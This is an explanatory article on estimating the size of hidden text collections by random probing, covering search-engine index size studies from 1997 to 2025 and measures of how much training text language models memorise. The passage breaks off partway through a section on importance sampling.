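# Random probing of search indexes and language models: can it estimate how much text a model has memorised?

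## What is being counted, and why must it be estimated?

Random probing is a way to estimate how much text a collection holds when outsiders cannot count it directly. They send it randomly chosen requests and infer the total from what comes back. Computer scientists began developing the method for web search engines in the late 1990s. More recently, researchers have tried something similar on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text, called its training text, and can later reproduce some of it word for word. Researchers give the model random prompts, check which outputs copy the training text, and use those copies to estimate how much the model could reproduce in total.

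A search engine's index and a language model's training text are both hidden corpora, collections of text that an outsider can reach only through answers to queries or prompts. A probe is a single query or prompt used to draw a sample. The question is whether random prompts can be used to estimate the share of its training text that a model can reproduce, or only to set a lower bound on that share. The answer depends largely on whether the corrections that statisticians apply to random search queries have an equivalent for models.

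### The search index

A search engine answers queries by consulting an index that its operator built in advance. The index lists the documents containing each word, so the engine doesn't have to read through the web for every query. *An example information retrieval problem*, a section of a 2008 textbook from Cambridge University Press, illustrates this with Shakespeare's plays. To find the plays that mention Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia, a computer could scan the collected works, a little under a million words. With an index, it only has to compare the entries for the three names to find *Antony and Cleopatra* and *Hamlet*. Google compares its own index to the one at the back of a book and says it covers "hundreds of billions of webpages", without giving an exact count.

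Search engines show users only the top matches for each query. In *Efficient Search Engine Measurements*, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich reported that in 2007 Google and Yahoo showed at most 1,000 results for any query, and a user could send a few thousand queries a day. A query with more matches than the search engine will show is called an overflowing query, and repeating it does not reveal the remaining matches.

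Copying the whole index through searches would take too long to be practical. Three thousand queries a day, each returning a full 1,000 results, would yield three million pages a day. At that rate, copying an index of 8 billion pages, roughly the size Google advertised in 2005, would take more than seven years, even if no page appeared twice. Programs that send searches through an interface can face a lower limit. The 2024 revision of Google's *Custom Search API* specification allows at most 100 results per query, however many documents match.

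### The size claims of 2005

Outsiders could not count the pages in a search index, so they had to rely on the operators' figures. In August 2005 Yahoo announced that its index covered just over 19.2 billion web documents, 1.6 billion images and more than 50 million audio and video files (BetaNews, *Yahoo Search Index Doubles Google*). The figure on Google's home page at the time was about 8 billion pages. Google told the journalist John Battelle that its scientists were "not seeing the increase claimed in the Yahoo! index" (Search Engine Watch, *More on the Total Database Size Battle and Googlewhacking With Yahoo*, 2005). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to count only unique pages that real searches return, and suggested that duplicates had inflated Yahoo's number (KDnuggets, *In Silicon Valley, a Debate Over the Size of the Web*, 2005, summarising a New York Times report).

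In late September Google removed the count of indexed pages, then 8.17 billion, from its home page. It claimed that its index was three times larger than its rivals' but gave no new count. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer products, said that absolute numbers had "become meaningless". CBS News' *Google Stops Boasting Index Size* used another of Mayer's statements, that the index had grown a thousandfold since the company's founding, to estimate its size at between 25 and 65 billion pages. If Yahoo's figure of 19.2 billion was accurate, three times that would be about 58 billion, or seven times the count Google had removed.

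Neither company could check the other's count, as Yahoo vice president Eckart Walther admitted to Search Engine Watch, which published the analysis *End Of Size Wars?*. Google's figure of 8 billion pages was its most conservative. With partly indexed pages included, the total may have been 9 to 11 billion or a bit more.

The two companies disagreed partly because they were counting different things, and some of that confusion is hard to remove. Search Engine Watch pointed to a site that republished the listings of the Open Directory, a public catalogue of websites. A search engine that indexes both the original and the copy counts those listings twice but gives its users almost nothing more. *Index size and estimation*, another section of the 2008 textbook, adds that a search engine can return a page it has never indexed, because indexed pages link to it, and that some indexed pages come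 up only when a user restricts the search to one website. An outside estimate has the same ambiguities, but it applies the same rule to every search engine, which the companies' own figures did not.

### What a language model holds

A language model consists of weights, a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and contains no list of documents. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it uses the weights to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "Harry", which a model might continue with "Potter" or "Truman", with the weights determining how likely each is. A decoding rule then selects one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next position.

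The decoding rule matters when measuring copying. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt in principle always gives the same output. Random decoding draws each token according to its probability, so the output can change from run to run.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the passage in about 60% of runs. If each has a probability of 0.5, which is still a confident prediction for a single word, the chance falls to roughly one in a thousand trillion.

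Lemley and Cooper describe a passage as memorised when the model's probabilities are so sharply peaked that one sequence from the training text dominates the alternatives, like a die weighted to land on 3 in 95% of throws. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta has released for download, the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and used greedy decoding. The most probable token had a very high probability at each step, and the output was verbatim text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

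Nobody can find a memorised passage by reading a model's weights. According to Lemley and Cooper, even a model's developers typically do not know precisely what it retains or where. They must probe the model like everybody else, though they can compare its outputs with the training text. Google, by contrast, could count the pages in its own index in 2005 but chose not to publish the result. A model's outputs are also imperfect evidence of memorisation, because a model can sometimes produce a run of training text by prediction alone.

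### Emission rate, memorised total and share

Researchers usually count copied text in 50-grams, which are runs of 50 consecutive tokens. These overlap, so a copied passage of 60 tokens contains 11 of them. Three figures based on these counts are easy to confuse. The emission rate is the share of a model's output that copies training text. The memorised total is the number of distinct training passages that the model has memorised, under a stated definition. The share memorised is that total divided by the number of passages in the training text.

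Suppose two models are each trained on 10 million tokens, or 200,000 non-overlapping passages of 50 tokens. Each then generates a million tokens in response to random prompts. Model A has memorised one passage and produces it a thousand times. Model B has memorised 200 passages and produces each once.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copied passages in the output | 1,000 | 200 |
| Emission rate | 5% | 1% |
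| Memorised total | 1 | 200 |
| Share of training text memorised | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

A's emission rate is five times B's, but A has memorised only one two-hundredth as much text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem and therefore reports the number of distinct 50-grams alongside the emission rate.

The emission rate is easy to estimate from a reasonably large sample of outputs because it is a simple proportion. The memorised total is harder to estimate because the chance that the next copied passage is new depends on which passages have already appeared. The number of distinct passages seen so far is only a lower bound, and it keeps rising as the model generates more text. Estimating the share also requires knowing the size of the training text, which the developers of many commercial models keep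 secret, and deciding how to count duplicates. If a memorised licence notice occurs a thousand times in the training text, it adds one passage to the memorised total, but it adds a thousand to the numerator of the share if every copy counts.

### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

The amount of text counted as memorised also depends on whether the tester may use the training text. Nasr and colleagues call a training passage extractable if someone without access to the training text can construct a prompt that makes the model produce the passage verbatim. They call it discoverable if the model produces it when given the words that precede it in the training text. To test for discoverable memorisation, the tester splits a stretch of training text into two parts, prompts the model with the first, and checks whether it produces the second.

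Anyone who holds the training text can measure discoverable memorisation directly by testing randomly chosen training passages and calculating the share that the model has memorised. Extractable memorisation is harder to measure. A single successful prompt proves that a passage is extractable, but proving that it is not would require ruling out every prompt that an outsider might try. A finite run of random prompts therefore cannot show that any passage is unextractable. Random decoding complicates both definitions because the same prompt may produce the passage on one run and not on the next, so the tester must decide how many attempts to allow or how high a probability to require.

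Early measurements under the two definitions differed by a factor of about 100,000. Nasr and colleagues report that earlier work found many models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training text when the prompt is about 50 tokens long. An extraction attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had confirmed the extraction of only about 0.00001% of that model's training text. The comparison is loose, because the figures come from different models and the team behind the attack had to check its matches by hand, but the gap is large enough to leave the true extractable share very uncertain.

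### Inclusion probability and the fish in the lake

Any estimate of a total from a sample must account for the inclusion probability, the chance that one random probe draws a given document or passage. This is the average, over all possible probes, of the chance that a probe returns the item, with each probe weighted by how often the sampler picks it. A long web page matches more queries than a page with one line on it, and a passage that a model produces after many different prompts is more likely to be drawn than one that appears only after its own opening words. In a million probes, a passage with an inclusion probability of one in a thousand turns up about a thousand times, while one with a probability of one in ten million has about a 10% chance of turning up at all.

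The classical way to estimate a total from a sample is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Nasr and colleagues explain it with fish in a lake. A researcher catches N fish, marks them and puts them back, waits, and then catches K fish, of which L carry a mark. If the marked fish have mixed with the rest, their share of the second catch should be close to their share of all the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about NK/L fish. If 100 fish are marked and 20 of the 80 in the second catch carry a mark, the estimate is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. For the same catch sizes, the estimate is larger when fewer fish in the second catch are marked, and the formula gives no estimate when none are.

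Two search engines can serve as the two catches. If one indexes N pages of the web, the other indexes K, and L pages are in both, then NK/L estimates the number of pages on the whole web. This assumes that each search engine picks its pages at random and independently of the other, an assumption that *Index size and estimation* describes as far from true.

The formula assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught and that the population does not change between the catches. A language model meets the second assumption fairly well, because its weights, and therefore the total it has memorised, stay the same until the developer trains it further. A search index changes all the time as the operator's crawlers, the programs that collect pages, revisit the web. Neither the index nor the model meets the first assumption. Some items are easier to draw than others and tend to appear in both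 catches, which makes L too large and the estimate too small.

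## What do random queries reveal about the size of a search index?

*A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines* (Bharat and Broder, 1998) describes a way to compare two search indexes without counting the pages in either. It applies the method to four of the main search engines of the time, AltaVista, HotBot, Excite and Infoseek. Bharat and Broder worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, which ran AltaVista, but the method needed only ordinary searches. Most of the errors in the results arise because some pages are more likely than others to be drawn by a random query.

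### Comparing two indexes through their overlap

To get words to search for, Bharat and Broder downloaded about 300,000 pages listed in Yahoo's web directory and compiled a lexicon of about 400,000 words, noting how common each one was. They left out extremely rare words, which might have been typing errors. A program then built random queries from the lexicon. These were either OR queries, which match pages containing any of four words, or AND queries, which match pages containing both of two words. The AND queries used only two words because three random words together often matched nothing. For these queries, the program paired rarer words with more common ones, within a range of frequencies chosen so that a pair would usually return between 1 and 100 results.

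The program sent each query to one search engine and picked a page at random from the first 100 results. To find out which other search engines held that page, it downloaded the page, took the eight or so words in it that were rarest in the lexicon, and sent them to every search engine as a single AND query. Bharat and Broder called this a strong query, since few pages have eight rare words in common. If the page's address appeared in a search engine's results, they counted the page as indexed by that engine. If any search engine returned more than ten results, they discarded the test. They used about 80% of the tests, because about a tenth of the sampled pages had no effective strong query and another tenth had content that kept changing.

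These tests yield two fractions for any pair of search engines. Let x be the fraction of pages sampled from index A that are also in index B, and y the fraction of pages sampled from B that are also in A. If the samples are fair, x times the size of A is the number of shared pages, and so is y times the size of B. It follows that

size of A / size of B = y / x.

In November 1997, 39% of the pages sampled from AltaVista were also in HotBot, and 50% of those sampled from HotBot were also in AltaVista, so AltaVista was about 0.50/0.39 = 1.28 times as large as HotBot. In summer 1997, the fractions had been 37% and 31%, which made AltaVista 0.84 times HotBot's size.

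The calculation cannot show how many pages either index held. The fractions would have been the same if AltaVista had 128 million pages and HotBot 100 million, or if they had 128,000 and 100,000, as long as the overlap shrank in proportion.

### Which pages random queries favour

The ratio is reliable only if a probe is equally likely to draw every page in an index. Bharat and Broder listed the reasons why it is not. The first, which they called query bias, is that long pages with varied text match more queries. The effect is stronger for AND queries than for OR queries. A page with 100 different words from the lexicon contains 4,950 possible pairs of them, while a page with 1,000 contains 499,500. If all pairs were equally likely, the longer page would match about a hundred times as many two-word AND queries, but only about ten times as many OR queries.

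Four words joined by OR match a great many pages, but the program looked only at the first 100, so a page that always ranks lower can never enter the sample. Bharat and Broder called this ranking bias. An AND query with fewer than 100 matches avoids it but is more biased towards long pages.

A bias towards long pages can distort the ratio. Suppose index A holds 100 long pages and 100 short ones, and index B holds only the same 100 long pages. A fair sample would correctly put A at twice the size of B, because half of A's pages are in B and all of B's are in A (1/0.5 = 2). But if a probe is ten times as likely to draw a long page as a short one, 1,000 of every 1,100 pages drawn from A will be long. About 91% of the sample will then be in B, and A will look only 1.1 times as large.

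The error disappears if the over-sampled pages are spread evenly through both indexes and their overlap. Bharat and Broder conjectured that this was roughly true, because OR and AND queries gave fairly similar results despite their different biases. The November figures cast some doubt on this. AltaVista came out 1.39 times as large as HotBot with OR queries and 1.17 times as large with AND queries. Compared with Infoseek, it came out 4.08 times as large with OR queries and 2.77 times with AND queries. Bharat and Broder suspected that Infoseek was selecting pages rich in text, which AND queries favour.

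They also had privileged access to AltaVista's index, so they could draw pages from it truly at random. In preliminary experiments, these pages turned up in other search engines less often than pages drawn by queries did, as one would expect if all the search engines tended to collect the same long, popular pages. The researchers published no figures for this test, so the size of the error is unknown, but random queries clearly exaggerate the overlap between search engines.

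Checking whether a page is present introduces errors too. The page may have changed since the search engine copied it, or the search engine may have indexed it under a different address. *Quantitative Comparisons of Search Engine Results* points out that software that extracts words from a page can miss some of them if the page is badly coded or too long. *Index size and estimation* adds that a search engine may mishandle an eight-word AND query or reject it as automated spam. Some of these errors cancel in the size ratio. When Bharat and Broder left out pages with changing content, the measured overlaps rose by about 10% but the size ratios stayed the same.

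An index can also change during the experiment, and a busy search engine may consult only part of it. Excite's coverage seemed to grow between two trials about 15 days apart, and Bharat and Broder could not tell whether the cause was a larger index or the switch from OR to AND queries. A search engine could sabotage the measurement by withholding pages that its competitors also have, though Bharat and Broder thought this unlikely.

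Researchers can in principle correct query bias by calculating each page's probability of being sampled and giving less weight to pages that are more likely to be drawn. Bharat and Broder described such a correction but did not apply it, because the probabilities were very hard to estimate. They argued that the bias was in some ways an advantage, since it favoured the pages people want to find. That is reasonable for comparing how useful two search engines are, but it doesn't help estimate how many pages they hold.

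### From ratios to page counts

To get absolute figures, Bharat and Broder had to borrow one. They first looked for the set of sizes that best fitted all the pairwise overlaps. Of the pages held by at least one of the four search engines in November 1997, AltaVista had 62%, HotBot 48%, Excite 20% and Infoseek 17%. Only 1.4% were in all four. AltaVista's publicity claimed 100 million pages, and if that was 62% of the total, the total was about 160 million. HotBot then had about 77 million and Excite 32 million. (The paper gives 17 million for Infoseek, but 17% of 160 million is 27 million, so this looks like a slip.)

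Bharat and Broder considered their ratios consistent with the sizes Search Engine Watch was publishing at the time. HotBot's 80 million and Infoseek's 30 million fit, but Excite's 55 million is far above their estimate. It is hard to tell which Excite figure was wrong, because the companies themselves reported the sizes in Search Engine Watch's *Search Engine Sizes* (2005).

Bharat and Broder then used capture-recapture again to estimate the size of the whole web. AltaVista held about half of each competitor's index. If it also held half of everything else, the web had about 200 million unchanging public pages. But search engines tend to find the same well-connected pages, so AltaVista's share of the whole web was probably below half. They therefore treated 200 million as a minimum.

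Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of NEC's research institute used real searches instead of random words. According to Penn State's *Smart Search*, they collected queries from NEC employees, reasoning that scientists look for less popular information, and downloaded every page that the search engines listed, about 150,000. In April 1998 they estimated that the web had at least 320 million pages. Their coverage figures for about December 1997, as listed by Chester (1999), were 34% of the web for HotBot and 28% for AltaVista, the two largest search engines. A month earlier, Bharat and Broder had found AltaVista ahead. The indexes may have changed in that month, but the choice of queries could also explain the different ranking.

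Their estimate of the total was no more stable. The statisticians Dobra and Fienberg later applied methods for estimating populations to Lawrence and Giles's work and arrived at 788 million pages, almost two and a half times the original figure (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016, *Estimating search engine index size variability*). For their next estimate, Lawrence and Giles examined 2,500 randomly chosen web servers instead of relying on search engines. They multiplied the average number of pages per server by the 2.8 million servers they believed existed, which gave 800 million pages in February 1999.

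Gulli and Signorini (2005), in *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages*, repeated Bharat and Broder's experiment on a much larger scale, with Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask. They extracted 2,190,702 terms from the more than 4 million pages in the Open Directory, which covers over 75 languages. They sorted the terms by frequency, cut the list into blocks of 20, and took one term from each block for each search engine. This gave them 438,141 one-word queries, compared with about 35,000 in English for Bharat and Broder. They then checked 486,752 addresses, which was simpler than before because all four search engines by then let users look up an address directly. Google held 76% of the sampled pages, Yahoo 69%, MSN 62% and Ask 58%.

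Gulli and Signorini used so many probes that chance hardly affected the coverage figures, which barely moved after the first 20,000 addresses. But more probes do not reduce bias, and the pairwise size ratios contradict each other by more than chance can explain. A direct comparison put Ask's index at 1.15 times the size of MSN's. Yet Google's index was 1.41 times as large as MSN's and 1.65 times as large as Ask's, which implies that Ask's was only 0.85 times the size of MSN's. True sizes would give the same ratio both ways, so Gulli and Signorini had to find a compromise that fitted all the ratios as well as possible.

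Their absolute figures again depended on the index sizes that the companies declared. Google claimed more than 8 billion pages and held, on average, 68% of each competitor's index. If it held the same share of the web, the web had nearly 12 billion pages. Averaging over the four search engines gave the 11.5 billion pages in the paper's title. But if Google's index was 1.65 times the size of Ask's, as estimated, Ask had nearly 5 billion pages, and it claimed only "more than 2 billion". Ask may have understated its index size, or the sample may have contained too many pages that every search engine holds, which would pull the ratio towards 1, as in the example of the long and short pages.

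### Random word pairs and Yahoo's 19.2 billion

When Yahoo claimed to index 19.2 billion web documents in August 2005, Matthew Cheney and Mike Perry at the University of Illinois tested the claim with a simpler method. They paired words at random from a list of 135,069, sent the pairs to Yahoo and Google, and counted the results. InternetNews' *Sizing Up the Search Competition* reports that they ran 10,012 searches in 18 hours and discarded queries with more than 1,000 results. Yahoo returned 146,330 results and Google 390,595, according to Network Computing's *Researchers Challenge Yahoo's Claims On Search Results* (2005). Yahoo's total was about 37% of Google's, and Yahoo returned more results than Google in only 307 of the searches (BetaNews, *Studies Question Yahoo's Index Size*). Cheney and Perry called Yahoo's claim "suspicious".

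One query in the test paired "heterolecithal" with "centerable's", two words that few people have ever used on the same page. Yahoo returned nothing for it, and InternetNews found that Google's results were all pages containing the word list used in the test. A page that reproduces the whole list matches all 9.1 billion possible pairs of its words, so it is the extreme case of query bias. To the extent that such pages made up the results, Cheney and Perry were comparing how many copies of the word list each company chose to show.

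Deleting the overflowing queries may have tilted the result further. For 13 of the first 15 queries that Cheney and Perry discarded, Yahoo had reported more results than Google. Cheney defended the choice by arguing that any large search engine covers the popular parts of the web, and that they differ in the obscure pages. This argument has some merit, but it assumes that a search engine shows every matching page it holds. Bharat and Broder's method depends much less on that assumption, because it tests whether a search engine can find a particular page from eight of that page's rarest words. Cheney and Perry had no such check, so a search engine that filtered out junk would have looked smaller in their test.

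The linguist Jean Véronis argued in the Dutch trade magazine Computable that random word pairs bring up word lists and spam, so returning fewer results could be a sign of better filtering. He thought that Yahoo had the larger index but that Google could search deeper into its own. Computable also published new figures. Across 10,034 queries, Yahoo returned 1.3 million results, about 65% of Google's 2.02 million. Google's average had risen from 39 results per query to about 200, so the mix of queries or the way of counting must have changed a good deal. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, whose web server had hosted the study, disowned it. In a disclaimer quoted in Veronis, *NCSA Issues Disclaimer on Google/Yahoo Study*, the centre said the study was the work of two students, who had revised it after the centre's staff raised several issues.

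### The counts that search engines report

Sampling pages is slow. A seemingly faster method uses the hit count, the total number of matches that search engines have often shown above the results. If we know what share of web pages contain a word, we can estimate the size of the whole index from that word's hit count alone. To measure such shares, Van den Bosch and colleagues collected 531,624 pages from the Open Directory and found the word "the" in 359,419 of them, or 67.6%. If Google reports 10 billion pages containing "the", its index should hold about 10/0.676 = 14.8 billion pages. They did this for 28 words, from very common to very rare, and averaged the estimates.

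In tests on collections of known size, the procedure's estimate was within 1.3% for other Open Directory pages and within 4% for the English Wikipedia, but 126% too high for an archive of New York Times articles. Estimates from individual words varied widely even when their average was accurate. For Wikipedia, the mean was 2.2 million articles and the standard deviation was about 1.4 million.

Van den Bosch and colleagues sent the same 28 words to Google and Bing every day from March 2006 to January 2015. Their estimate of the size of Google's index peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011. It was 1.96 billion on November 24, 2014, and 45.7 billion six weeks later. They argued that most, if not all, of this variation was in the indexes themselves, because the hit counts of different words rose and fell together, and 20 of the 24 changes that Google announced to its indexing or ranking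 coincided with a jump in the estimate.

This evidence fits another explanation equally well. As they acknowledge, search engines usually estimate hit counts from the part of the index they have read, and a change in how Google does this would also shift the counts for all the words at once. It seems more likely that Google changed a formula, or that the count was faulty for a while, than that it discarded more than nine tenths of its index and restored it within weeks. Hit counts also varied over much shorter periods. When Kilgarriff, in *Googleology is Bad Science* (2007), repeated 30 queries the next day, 9 of the counts differed by more than 10% and 6 by a factor of two. He attributed this to queries reaching different computers, which hold different data and update at different times.

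De Kunder, who co-wrote the 2016 study, continued the series on a website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (2025), until Google made automatic collection too difficult. The last figure, for January 15, 2025, is at least 3.98 billion indexed pages. Yahoo and Ask had already stopped showing totals.

Google's own figures are far larger than the estimates from hit counts. In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, who works on search at Google, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer asked him whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. He answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," and agreed that the number had later come down for a time. His answer only weakly confirms the lawyer's number, though that number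 fits the "hundreds of billions" that Google gives publicly. If it is roughly right, the index in 2020 was eight times as large as the highest estimate from hit counts and a hundred times as large as the last one. The dates differ, but no plausible change in the web would explain so large a difference.

Nayak's testimony also helps to explain the gap. A simple query can match 10 million pages, and reading a word's whole list in the index would take Google too long. Instead, Google sorts the lists so that pages likely to be good come first, and stops once it has some tens of thousands of candidates. Further rounds of ranking reduce these to a few hundred. A hit count for a common word therefore cannot be a full count. Random probes will also miss any page that is far down the list for every common word it contains, unless a probe happens to include a word from the page that is rare enough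 to have a short list.

Google published a much larger number, 130 trillion, in 2016. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2018) explains that this number referred to pages Google knew of, which were not necessarily in the index, and that the company later dropped it. Better information may come from the remedies that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set out in December 2025, which include disclosure of information about Google's search index. However, the disclosures are meant for competitors, and Google has appealed, as PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports.

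## Can the bias of random queries be corrected?

Suppose a researcher sends every query on a fixed list to a search engine and adds up the number of results. The total overstates the number of pages, because a page that matches 300 queries is counted 300 times. Sending a random tenth of the list and multiplying the count by ten gives about the same inflated total. But if the researcher knows how many queries on the list would return a given page, they can correct the overcount by counting each appearance of that page as 1 divided by that number.

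Researchers call such a list a query pool, and a document's degree is the number of queries in the pool that would return it. The correction that Bharat and Broder described in 1998 but did not apply becomes feasible with an efficient way to find each sampled document's degree.

### Weighting documents by their degree

Broder, Fontoura, Josifovski and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating corpus size via queries*, counted each returned document as one divided by its degree. A page with degree 300 adds 1/300 every time a query returns it, so over the whole pool it adds exactly 1. The weight of a query is the sum of these fractions over all the documents it returns, and the estimate is

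number of documents = pool size × mean weight of a query.

For example, in a pool of four queries, document 1 might match queries 1, 2 and 3, document 2 only query 1, and document 3 only query 4.

| Query | Documents returned | Raw hits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 3 |

The raw hits add up to 5, but the weights add up to 3, which is the number of documents.

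This holds because a document of degree d appears in the results of d queries and adds 1/d to the weight of each, for a total of 1. The sum of all the weights is therefore the number of documents that at least one query returns. Multiplying the mean weight by the pool size gives this sum.

The researcher doesn't have to send the whole pool. If the queries are a random sample, their mean weight equals the pool's mean weight on average, so the estimate is unbiased even for a small sample. Any one estimate can still be far off. In the example, a single random query gives an estimate of 5.3, 1.3, 1.3 or 4, and these average to the correct value, 3.

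Inclusion probabilities lead to the same rule. A random query returns a document of degree d with probability d divided by the pool size. The importance weight, which corrects for unequal chances of being drawn, is one over that probability.

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich give the exact formula for the number of documents, which is the pool size times the average number of results per query, divided by the average degree of a document. In the example this is 4 × 1.25 / 1.67 = 3. The average degree has to be taken over documents, but the researcher sees hits. Document 1 supplies three of the five hits, so the average degree among the hits is 2.2, and dividing the five hits by 2.2 gives only 2.3 documents. Counting each hit as one over its own degree avoids this mistake.

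### Why nonsense queries work well

One of the pools Broder's team used consists of strings of eight digits, such as 20471938. These strings suit the estimator well. There are exactly 100 million of them, so the size of the pool is known without compiling a list, and a program can draw one at random by generating eight digits. Most of them match few pages, so they rarely overflow. A page's degree is also easy to find, because the program only has to count the different eight-digit strings in the page's text, whereas the same page could match hundreds of thousands of queries made of word pairs. Digits also appear in pages in many languages.

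Queries that resemble real searches would be worse because, as Bar-Yossef and Gurevich point out, real searches are likely to have more matches than a search engine will show.

The estimator misses the many pages that contain no eight-digit string. Broder, Fontoura and colleagues had two ways of extending the estimate to the whole collection. The first requires a random sample of documents. If a fifth of the sampled documents contain a string from the pool, the collection is five times as large as the estimate for the pool.

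The second method replaces the random sample with another pool of queries, which should be uncorrelated with the first, meaning that a page containing a query from one pool is no more or less likely than other pages to contain one from the other. The formula is the one used to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose 500 pages match the digit pool, 500 match a pool of words, and 250 match both. The collection then has 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000 pages, including 250 that match neither pool. The degree-weighted estimator can estimate all three numbers, because a program can check the text of each returned page for queries from the other pool.

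Real pools are probably at least slightly correlated. A long page has room for more numbers and more words, so the overlap tends to be too large. If 400 pages in the example matched both pools, the estimate would fall to 625.

Both methods also have a random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of queries sampled, so fifty times as many queries make it about seven times smaller. A few queries with very large weights can cause much of this error, because a small sample gives too low an estimate if it misses them and too high an estimate if it includes any of them.

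The first method does not depend on uncorrelated pools, but it needs a random sample of documents. Such a sample is easy to draw from a collection on one's own computer, though Bharat and Broder had failed to solve the problem of drawing one from a commercial search engine.

### Drawing documents evenly

*Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index* (Bar-Yossef and Gurevich, 2008) describes two ways to draw documents from a search engine with nearly equal probability. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich had presented both at a conference in 2006, and Broder's team used their techniques to obtain random documents.

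The first is rejection sampling, in which a program draws documents unevenly and then discards some of those that come up too often. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich illustrate it with 100 documents and two queries. Query 1 returns 99 documents, query 2 returns two, and one document is in both lists. If the program picked a query at random and then picked one of its results at random, it would draw the document returned only by query 2 about 50 times as often as any document returned only by query 1.

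Two rounds of rejection remove this imbalance. In the first, the program keeps query 1 with probability 99/100 and query 2 with probability 2/100, in proportion to their number of results. It then picks a random document from the kept query's results. In the second round, it keeps the shared document with probability 1/2, because that document has degree 2, and always keeps any other. A document that only query 1 returns is selected in one attempt with probability 1/2 × 99/100 × 1/99 = 1/200. For a document that only query 2 returns, the probability is 1/2 × 2/100 × 1/2 = 1/200. The shared document can come from either query, which doubles its probability to 1/100, and the second rejection halves it back to 1/200.

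Half the attempts in this example produce a document. The share is much smaller on a real search engine, because most queries return far fewer results than the limit and most documents match many queries. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich report that the most efficient of these samplers needed about 2,000 queries for each document. At 3,000 queries a day, a sample of 1,000 documents would take almost two years.

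Their second method is a random walk, which doesn't require a pool compiled in advance. The program starts at some document, sends a random query that the document matches, and picks a random document from the results as a possible next step. Without correction, the walk would visit documents of high degree too often. The program therefore accepts every move to a document of equal or lower degree, but accepts a move to one of higher degree with a probability equal to the current degree divided by the new one. For example, it accepts a move from a document of degree 10 to one of degree 40 a quarter of the time. After enough steps, the walk is about equally likely to be at any document it can reach.

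Bar-Yossef and Gurevich tested both methods on a search engine they had built, with 2.4 million English pages from the Open Directory. Rejection sampling showed no bias related to document length, and the random walk showed only a slight bias.

Thomas and Hawking (2007) got less encouraging results when they independently tested the two methods in *Evaluating Sampling Methods for Uncooperative Collections*. Their six collections ranged from a calendar with 1,049 entries to about 1.2 million government web pages. They divided each collection into ten equal groups by document length and checked whether each group supplied a tenth of the sample. Rejection sampling failed this check on all six collections, and the random walk failed on all but the archives of two technical mailing lists. In most cases the samples contained too many long documents.

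The pools were probably part of the problem. For most collections, Thomas and Hawking used only 1% of the five-word phrases in the documents, and a short document is unlikely to contain any of them. When they raised the share to 10%, rejection sampling improved on most collections. The calendar's entries averaged four words, so most could not contain a five-word phrase, and rejection sampling returned seven entries more than 15 times each.

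Thomas and Hawking had the documents, so they could take as many phrases as they liked. An outsider has to take phrases from some other sample, and if that sample is biased, the pool will be too.

The random walk was not limited to such a small pool, since it could use every five-word phrase, and it used at least 1,000 queries for each document. It was still biased towards long documents in some collections. Thomas and Hawking were not certain why, but they suspected that the queries the sampler matched to a document differed from those the search engine matched to it. Every method in this section depends on knowing a document's degree, and such mismatches make the degree wrong.

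### Predicted and actual degree

A researcher normally calculates a page's degree by counting how many of the pool's queries appear in its text. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich call this the predicted degree. The actual degree depends on how the search engine handles those queries and can be much lower.

Overflow is an important cause, since a page may rank too low to be shown for a phrase it contains. The full 2010 version of the paper lists several other causes. The search engine may read only the first part of a long page, or treat two words separated by a comma differently from the researcher's program. It may hide a page because the results already include a near-copy or another page from the same website. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich also note errors in the opposite direction. A page can come up for a word that appears only in links pointing to it, which a program that looks at the page's text cannot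 predict.

The researcher can easily remove errors of this last kind by discarding any result whose text does not contain the query. The actual degree is then the number of queries that appear in the page and also return it, so it cannot exceed the predicted degree.

The remaining errors all lower the estimate. If the predicted degree is too high, its reciprocal is too low, and the page counts for less than one document. Suppose the search engine in the four-query example shows only one result per query, and query 1 shows document 2. Document 1 still contains the words of three queries, but only queries 2 and 3 return it. The weights add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.67 with the predicted degree of 3, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 3 with the actual degree of 2.

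On average, the estimate based on predicted degrees equals the true number of documents times the mean ratio of actual to predicted degree. If the search engine typically returns a page for only a quarter of the pool's queries that the page contains, the estimate will be 75% too low. Using more queries reduces the random error but not this bias.

Broder's team tried to avoid the problem by choosing queries unlikely to overflow and removing terms that were common in a separate collection. This only partly works, because a term can be rare in that collection but common on the web, and a stricter cut-off also removes harmless queries.

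### Importance sampling with query-document pairs

In 2007 Bar-Yossef and Gurevich replaced rejection sampling with importance sampling, which keeps the unevenly drawn documents and gives each one a weight. They treated a query-document pair as a single draw instead of choosing the query and the document in two separate procedures.

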